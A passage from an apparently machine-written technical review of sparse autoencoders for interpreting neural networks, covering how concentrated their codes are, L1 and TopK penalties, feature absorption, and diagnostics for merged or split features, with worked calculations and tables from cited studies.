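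The paper also measured overlap between directions with the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others. The dictionaries learned by matching pursuit had more overlap overall than the standard ones, but the latents chosen together on an input had less. Each new latent chosen therefore mostly adds information that the reconstruction doesn't already contain.

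Picking the best direction at each step does not guarantee the best sum. Take three directions,

$$d_1 = (1,0,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1,0), \quad d_3 \approx (0.6,\,0.6,\,0.53),$$

and let the input differ from both the mean and the bias by $(1,1,0)$. The matches are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the encoder picks $d_3$ first and explains 72% of the squared length. The second step brings this to only 76%, whereas $d_1$ and $d_2$ together would have rebuilt the input exactly. The greedy code has a concentration ratio of 0.95 at $m=1$, compared with 0.50 for the exact code, but it is the worse of the two with two latents. A dictionary trained together with this encoder may avoid such cases, but nothing in the method rules them out.

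### How an L1 penalty limits the tail

A penalty on the sum of activations leaves the encoder as it is but limits how much energy can lie outside the strongest latents. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) proves such a bound for autoencoders that help suppress a language model's knowledge of particular people. If a code's total energy is 1, the energy outside its top $m$ latents is at most $(\sum_i z_i)^2/m$.

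A small change to the argument makes the bound four times as tight. Sort the activations from largest to smallest, and let $T$ be the sum of the first $m$ and $R$ the sum of the rest. The largest activation outside the top $m$ is no larger than the average inside it, which is $T/m$. Hence

$$\sum_{i>m} z_{(i)}^2 \;\le\; \frac{T}{m}\sum_{i>m} z_{(i)} \;=\; \frac{TR}{m} \;\le\; \frac{(T+R)^2}{4m} \;=\; \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{4m} .$$

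The last inequality holds because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Dividing by the total energy gives

$$\text{energy share of the top } m \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{N}{4m}, \qquad N = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2} .$$

$N$ is the participation ratio computed from the activations themselves, one of the effective numbers of latents introduced earlier. For autoencoder A, $N$ is about 9.1, so the bound guarantees the top three latents at least 24% of the energy, far less than the 94% they actually have. For B, $N$ is 32, and the bound gives no information about the top three latents, but it is exact for the top 16, which have 50% of the energy.

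An L1 penalty lowers $\sum_i z_i$, but the guaranteed share depends on $N$. Halving every activation halves the penalty and leaves $N$ unchanged, so the penalty can shrink the whole code without concentrating it.

When the decoder directions are orthonormal and fixed, one can calculate the effect exactly. With the loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, the best activation is $\lambda/2$ below the value that gives the smallest error, or zero if that would be negative. This takes the same amount from every active latent and so removes a larger fraction of the weak ones. Applied to the input $4d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + u$ from the worked case, it gives:

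| $\lambda$ | Activations | EV(1) | EV(all) | Concentration ratio at $m=1$ | Energy share of the top latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.696 | 0.957 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.913 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.652 | 0.783 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

As the penalty grows, the code looks more concentrated by both measures, but the top latent explains less of the variance. The ratio rises only because the variance explained by the full reconstruction falls even faster. The energy share rises more than the ratio because shrinkage leaves part of each active direction in the residual, which the energy share does not count.

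Recomputing the activations after training can undo the shrinkage. In the last row, the two active latents would return to 4 and 2, the full code would explain 0.87 of the variance, and the ratio would fall to 0.80. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Training with an L1 penalty therefore has another disadvantage besides shrinkage, probably a worse choice of active latents or a worse dictionary.

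An L1 penalty doesn't reliably produce a concentrated code in practice either. The CLIP autoencoders with ReLU reconstructed worse from a few latents than those with TopK, and more than 2,000 of their latents were active on each image, according to the published proportions of zeros. However, the L1 penalties in that comparison were weak. Munigety's GPT-2 autoencoder, also trained with an L1 penalty, recovered 84% of the variance with ten latents, but on much simpler data. In Delisle and Tan's seed experiment, the penalty made training runs agree but did not concentrate PC1 in a single latent.

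### Adding a penalty to TopK

TopK avoids shrinkage, but it has no term that favours a concentrated code over a less concentrated one with the same error. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested two penalties that might have this effect, training a separate autoencoder with each. Both penalties act on the activations before TopK removes any.

One is an L1 penalty on only the latents that TopK does not select for the input. It is meant to stop latents from responding weakly to inputs where they aren't needed, and it leaves the selected activations alone. The other penalises the ratio

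$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}},$$

where $a_i$ is latent $i$'s activation before selection. This is the square root of $N$, computed over both selected and unselected latents. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change it, so uniform shrinkage brings no gain. Differentiating the ratio shows that it pushes activations up if they are above $\sum_i a_i^2/\sum_i a_i$ and down if they are below. For activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the dividing line is 2.75, so the penalty raises the first and lowers the others. It can therefore introduce an error opposite to shrinkage, by making the strongest activation too large, although the reconstruction loss works against this.

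Jacquier and colleagues apply both penalties only to latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the batch. An unselected latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a penalty could only push it down. Without this restriction, the first penalty left 2,514 of 8,192 latents dead in one CLIP autoencoder, up from 40.

They trained autoencoders with $k$ equal to 32, 64 and 128 on vectors from three vision models, then varied the number of latents kept at test time. Below $k$, only the ratio penalty reduced the error, and its advantage grew as they kept fewer latents. The penalty on unselected latents left the error there almost the same as with ordinary TopK. Above $k$, the error of ordinary TopK rose again, while both penalties kept it nearly flat. Multi-TopK has a similar effect, probably because all three methods discourage spurious activations outside the top $k$ during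 training.

The ratio penalty is the clearest example here of training that improves the part of the curve that matters to someone who reads only a few labels. This result does not follow from the penalty's definition alone, because the penalty rewards unequal activations, while the test measured reconstruction error, which falls only if the strongest latents rebuild more of the vector.

The improvement didn't come at the expense of the full reconstruction, partly because the researchers chose penalty strengths that kept it about as good as without a penalty. These are the results on ImageNet with $k=64$:

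| Vision model | Training | Explained variance | Monosemanticity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | TopK | 0.824 | 0.464 | 4 |
| | Penalty on unselected | 0.824 | 0.505 | 1 |
| | Ratio penalty | 0.826 | 0.483 | 12 |
| SigLIP2 | TopK | 0.827 | 0.576 | 200 |
| | Penalty on unselected | 0.828 | 0.591 | 158 |
| | Ratio penalty | 0.830 | 0.575 | 238 |
| Supervised ViT | TopK | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0 |
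| | Penalty on unselected | 0.810 | 0.309 | 0 |
| | Ratio penalty | 0.824 | 0.289 | 0 |

The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate the same latent, with more weight on pairs that activate it strongly. Similarity is the cosine between the image vectors that the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct, so the score does not independently measure what the images show. As a check, Jacquier and colleagues also calculated the fraction of each latent's activating images that belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. For CLIP with $k=32$, this fraction averaged 22% with ordinary TopK, 28% with the penalty on unselected latents and 23% with the ratio penalty.

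The penalty that hardly changed the curve below $k$ improved both measures more than the one that concentrated the reconstruction, which made almost no difference to monosemanticity on SigLIP2. An ordinary L1 penalty, which also acts on the selected latents, reduced explained variance much more sharply as its strength grew than the penalty on unselected latents alone, and its best monosemanticity score was lower.

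Jacquier and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only the $m$ strongest latents on each image. The latents are ranked separately for each image, as in a recovery curve, whereas the probes in SAEBench use the same few latents on every text. For CLIP with $k=64$, accuracy averaged over $m$ from 1 to 32 was about 0.60 with ordinary TopK and 0.73 with the ratio penalty. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.82 for both, so the average concentration ratio for probe accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.88. Chance accuracy is about 0.1%, so subtracting it would barely change these ratios. For the supervised model, average accuracy rose only from 0.75 to 0.78, perhaps because its strongest latents already identified the class well.

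## What does high or low concentration say about the learned features?

A concentration ratio depends on how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction, not on what the latent represents. Jacquier and colleagues' ratio penalty moved more of the reconstruction into the strongest latents, but on SigLIP2 the images that activated a latent were no more alike than before. Very different dictionaries can have the same ratio, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

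### One latent doing the work of two

It is reasonable to read high concentration as success, as Yao and colleagues did with concept probes, but absorption also raises the ratio. If a network represents each input by a few strong concepts, and the autoencoder has one latent for each concept, the strongest latents supply most of the vector and you can tell from their labels what the vector contains. Each of these latents should then also fire on every input that contains its concept, but with absorption some of them don't.

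*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) coined the term and proved that an L1 penalty favours absorption when one concept implies another. For example, the parent concept "starts with S" and the child concept "the word *short*" might have orthonormal directions $p$ and $c$. If the decoder bias equals the mean and the input differs from the mean by $p + c$, the result is the same as with "Lily" and female words. Using a single latent along $p + c$, rather than one latent for each direction, raises the top latent's share from half to all, but the latent for "starts with S" no longer fires on "short".

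There are also cases in between. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of the parent that the child's latent has absorbed, so that its direction is $c + \delta p$, rescaled to length one, and the parent's latent supplies the remaining $(1-\delta)\,p$. The two contributions add up to $p + c$ for every $\delta$, so the full reconstruction is always perfect. Keeping only the child's latent gives

$$\text{EV}(1) = 1 - \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{2} .$$

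| Fraction absorbed | Child's and parent's activations | Sum of activations | EV(1) | Energy share of the top latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.12, 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum of activations falls with each row of the table, so an L1 penalty pushes towards full absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C2R* that full absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Both kinds of training therefore favour absorption, which makes the code look more concentrated and the parent's label less reliable.

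Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with four orthogonal features, one of which fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, a four-latent autoencoder recovered all of them. When one of the rare features could occur only together with the common one, its latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. When the common feature's strength also varied slightly, absorption was only partial. On an input with both features at strength 1, the absorbing latent had an activation of 1.27 and the common feature's latent 0.22, which gives the absorbing latent 97% of the energy.

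Merging can also go the other way, with the specific concepts disappearing into the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here it is the parent's latent that fires. Suppose $n$ related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together, and each differs from their shared direction by a residual of squared length $\alpha^2$. If training charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, coding every concept separately costs $n\lambda$. Coding only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $n\alpha^2$. The shared code is cheaper when

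$$\lambda > \frac{n\,\alpha^2}{n-1} .$$

On artificial data, this boundary predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. The shared code also has a concentration ratio of 1 at $m=1$, but its full explained variance is lower because the reconstruction omits the differences between the fruits. Absorption in the original sense leaves nothing out of the reconstruction, so it can't be detected from the full explained variance.

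### Finding absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct letter is known for every token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, then chose the latent that best detected the letter. They added more latents as long as each raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the chosen latents were inactive. For these tokens, they estimated how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.

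They counted a token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's decoder direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. The cosine requirement is weak because Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.02 with the probe. Most of the evidence for absorption therefore comes from the latent's effect on the model's answer.

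In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, a latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but that effect was no longer significant after the researchers subtracted the S component from the latent's direction.

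This case also shows that absorption may change a concentration ratio very little. If the probe points along the parent's direction, that direction accounts for 0.12², or 1.4%, of the squared length of the absorbing latent's contribution. Moving it to a separate latent would lower the top latent's share of the pair's energy from 100% to about 98.6%, compared with 50% in the example with equal strengths. The effect would be larger if a latent absorbed many parents at once, but an ordinary-looking ratio is not evidence that the general latents are firing where they should.

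Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it excludes cases in which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token.

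Later training methods have reduced the absorption rate a good deal. Jin and colleagues compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka, OrtSAE (which penalises similar decoder directions) and their own penalty, C2R. C2R treats each latent's activations over a batch as a vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors for pairs of latents with similar directions. For example, suppose the parent occurs 25 times in a batch of 100 inputs and the child occurs in 5 of those, both at strength 1. The activations add up to 30 with separate latents and to 27.1 with full absorption, so an L1 penalty is lower with absorption. The C2R sum is $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5} = 7.24$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10} = 7.63$ with absorption, so C2R is lower with separate latents.

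The table gives absorption rates for dictionaries with $k=100$. The Gemma columns are averages over five training runs. The last column gives each latent's largest cosine similarity with another latent's direction, averaged over all latents.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Largest cosine (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
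| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.10 |

The reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions almost equally well in all four cases, so a fivefold difference in absorption hardly affects the usual scores for the full code. Absorption rates also differ greatly between language models, and it is unclear why Qwen's are so low. They come from a single run and a single layer, and decoder similarity does not explain them, since the largest cosine for BatchTopK averages 0.27 on Qwen, not much below the 0.33 on Llama.

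### The limit of one latent per input

If merging continues without limit, one latent represents everything in an input. This is the infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$. It reconstructs perfectly, but Gao and colleagues call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Its concentration ratio and its energy share at $m=1$ are both 1, so no measure of concentration within one input is enough by itself to measure quality.

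Real dictionaries are very far from this limit when the inputs are varied. For one latent to account for 90% of a vector's squared length, the squared cosine between them must be at least 0.9. Covering every direction in 768 dimensions this closely would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders also gives results far from the limit when extrapolated to $k=1$, with an explained variance of 0.25 for about a million latents and 0.28 for 16 million. But the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries, because its second term leaves 27% of the variance unexplained at any size, while the limiting case leaves none.

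On narrow data, a dictionary can be large enough to store a separate latent for each input. Munigety's prompts about two people can take at most 23,520 forms, so a dictionary with that many latents could do this. His had 1,024 and could not. Still, interpreting a high ratio on a small or repetitive dataset requires comparing the number of latents with the number of distinct inputs. A latent that ranks first only on near-copies of one text has memorised that text, regardless of its label.

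### Wrong features can reconstruct better than the right ones

Merging happens even without a hierarchy if the autoencoder has too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial data in which five features each fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another started at the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. Negative correlations produced negative components.

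A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose feature $f_0$ is present with probability $q$ when $f_1$ is present and $r$ when $f_1$ is absent, always at strength 1, and that the code has room for $f_1$'s latent but not for $f_0$'s. Outputting the average strength of $f_0$ then minimizes the average squared error along $f_0$. That average is $q$ with $f_1$ and $r$ without. The decoder bias can supply $r$, so $f_1$'s latent should add $q - r$ of the direction of $f_0$, whether or not $f_0$ is present. With $q = 0.7$ and $r = 0.3$, this lowers the average squared error along $f_0$ from 0.37 to 0.21 on inputs that contain $f_1$.

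In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 against one built from the true feature directions and limited to the same L0. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the one built from the true directions. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the one built from the true directions, even though their latents barely resembled the true features.

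They did not measure concentration, but part of the answer follows from the set-up. Cutting the correct code from 11 latents to 5 is the same truncation used in a recovery curve. The autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 must have a concentration ratio close to 1 at $m=5$, as the BatchTopK autoencoders did at $m=20$. The correct code must have a lower ratio because its remaining latents also contribute to the reconstruction. The wrong dictionary therefore scores higher on both the ratio and the variance explained by five latents. Reporting both measures reveals a poor full reconstruction, but not mixed features. How the energy is divided among the five latents in either code is unknown.

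Setting L0 too high also led to mixed features, though many latents stayed correct. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is around 200 for the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B that they studied, and that most public autoencoders have an L0 that is too low. The estimate is indirect, based on how strongly latents overlap with arbitrary inputs and on the L0 at which concept probes work best. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

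*SynthSAEBench* tests the link between reconstruction and correct features on a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per input. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, explained the most variance across the range of L0 values tested, but their latents matched the directions of the true features poorly and were poor detectors of them. Matryoshka autoencoders explained less variance but had the best directions and detectors. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, increased the variance that matching pursuit explained but made its learned features worse.

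The benchmark doesn't measure concentration either. Matching pursuit would probably look concentrated, since its first step removes as much error as any single latent in its dictionary could. If so, the most concentrated design here would be among the worst at finding features, but only recovery curves could confirm this.

In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, the active features have average strengths between 4 and 5 and vary only moderately around them. If all 34 had the same strength and no overlap, the top ten would have 29% of the energy, and the actual variation raises this only somewhat. An autoencoder that recovered every feature perfectly would therefore have a fairly diffuse code, and a highly concentrated code would be a sign that it had merged features. This follows from how the benchmark sets the strengths, and nobody knows whether the concepts in a language model are as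 evenly balanced. In a variant with more variable strengths, every kind of autoencoder learned directions closer to the true ones but detected the features less accurately, because weak firings were hard to distinguish from overlap between features.

### Three sources of a diffuse code

A low ratio is often a good sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If these directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the top latent of a perfect code explains only a quarter of the variation. A reader needs all four labels to know what the vector contains, and a code that needed fewer would have merged some of the concepts.

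The same energy share can arise from a single concept. Suppose four latents all have the direction $d$, each supplies a quarter of it, and the input differs from the mean by $d$. The energy share of the top latent is again 1/4, but the latents' contributions now add up in length, not in squared length, so that

$$\text{EV}(m) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{4}\right)^2 .$$

The top latent explains 44% of the variation and the top two explain 75%, compared with 25% and 50% for the four separate concepts. So a concentration ratio well above the energy share is a sign that the strongest latents point in similar directions.

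This differs from the usual kind of feature splitting, such as separate latents for a capital and a lowercase "L". Those two latents fire on different tokens, so the recovery curve for a single token need not change. Splitting makes the code for one input more diffuse only when the resulting latents fire together. Chanin and colleagues found the "L" pair in a Gemma Scope autoencoder because a probe for the letter improved markedly when it could use both latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and also requires an F1 score above 0.4 before it treats a latent as representing a letter.

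The third possibility is a concept whose values lie on a curve, as days of the week may lie on a circle. Suppose 12 latents point in directions 30 degrees apart around a circle centred on the mean. A value along one of these directions needs one latent, while a value halfway between two of them needs both, each with an activation of 0.52. Keeping only one of the two then explains 73% of the variation. This is close to the 75% that two exact duplicates would give, so a single ratio isn't enough to distinguish a duplicated concept from a curved one. The cosine between neighbouring latents on the circle is 0.87, which also looks like near-duplication.

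What separates them is how the latents behave as the input changes:

| Source of the diffuse code | Directions of the top latents | Firing across inputs | Ratio compared with energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several concepts | Close to right angles | Each also fires without the others | About equal |
| One concept in several latents | Nearly parallel | Together, in fixed proportions | Higher |
| Values on a curve | Neighbours similar, the group spans few dimensions | Neighbours hand over gradually | Higher between latents, equal on them |

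Small edits to the text can provide the inputs. Replacing "Canada" with "France" should turn off the latent for "starts with C" and leave the one for "country" active. Going through the days of the week should move activity from one latent to the next around the circle. Duplicate latents should become more or less active together under every edit. *SynthSAEBench* contains no curved concepts and leaves them to future work, partly because it is hard to say what a correct autoencoder should do with them. These signs therefore haven't yet been tested against known answers at that scale.

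### Checking a reading of the ratio

Decoder cosines among the strongest latents active on an input reveal duplication, curves and, when negative, the kind of cancellation that occurs in the tiling of PC1. They can't reveal absorption, because the parent's latent doesn't fire, so one has to compare the top latent with similar inactive latents as well. In the example with equal strengths, the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its inactive parent. In the case of "short", the cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, so an absence of close neighbours doesn't rule absorption out.

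Checking whether parent latents fire is more direct, but it requires labelled concepts. One trains a probe for the concept, collects the inputs it classifies correctly, and counts how often the corresponding latent fails to fire. If absorption causes the concentration, these failures should be more common on inputs with high ratios than on inputs with low ones. A weakly firing parent can also be a sign of absorption, but a count of complete failures would miss it. In the four-feature experiment, the parent's latent dropped from an activation of 1 to 0.22 when the child appeared.

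The next check is to repeat the measurement with dictionaries of several sizes. For the input $p + c$, a small dictionary might have room only for $p$, so the full code explains half of the variation, all of it through the top latent, and the ratio is 1. A larger dictionary with separate latents for $p$ and $c$ explains all of the variation, with a ratio of 1/2. A still larger one might merge the two, and the ratio would return to 1. A ratio that is stable across sizes, with top latents that keep their meaning, is therefore better evidence than a high ratio at one size. It isn't conclusive, since absorption tends to increase with width and two large dictionaries may share the same merged latent.

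Delisle and Tan, and Gerasimov and colleagues, counted latents from different dictionaries as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7. This rule matches a latent along $p + c$ with one along $p$, because their cosine is 0.707. A stricter threshold, or a comparison of the inputs on which the two latents fire, would distinguish them.

The number of active latents also needs checking, because too small a $k$ both mixes features and raises the ratio. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check it without labels. They project each input onto every decoder direction, sort the results over a whole batch and take a value well below the top, where the latents should be unrelated to the input. Mixed latents overlap with many unrelated inputs, which makes this value larger. In the 50-feature test, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply when L0 was too low but was nearly flat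 over a long range above that, so the check is better at ruling out too small a $k$ than at finding the right one.

Similar concentration scores don't show that two sparse autoencoders learned the same features, which requires comparing their latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can function similarly without learning reproducible features. Two dictionaries with the same recovery curve may therefore give a reader different labels for the same token.
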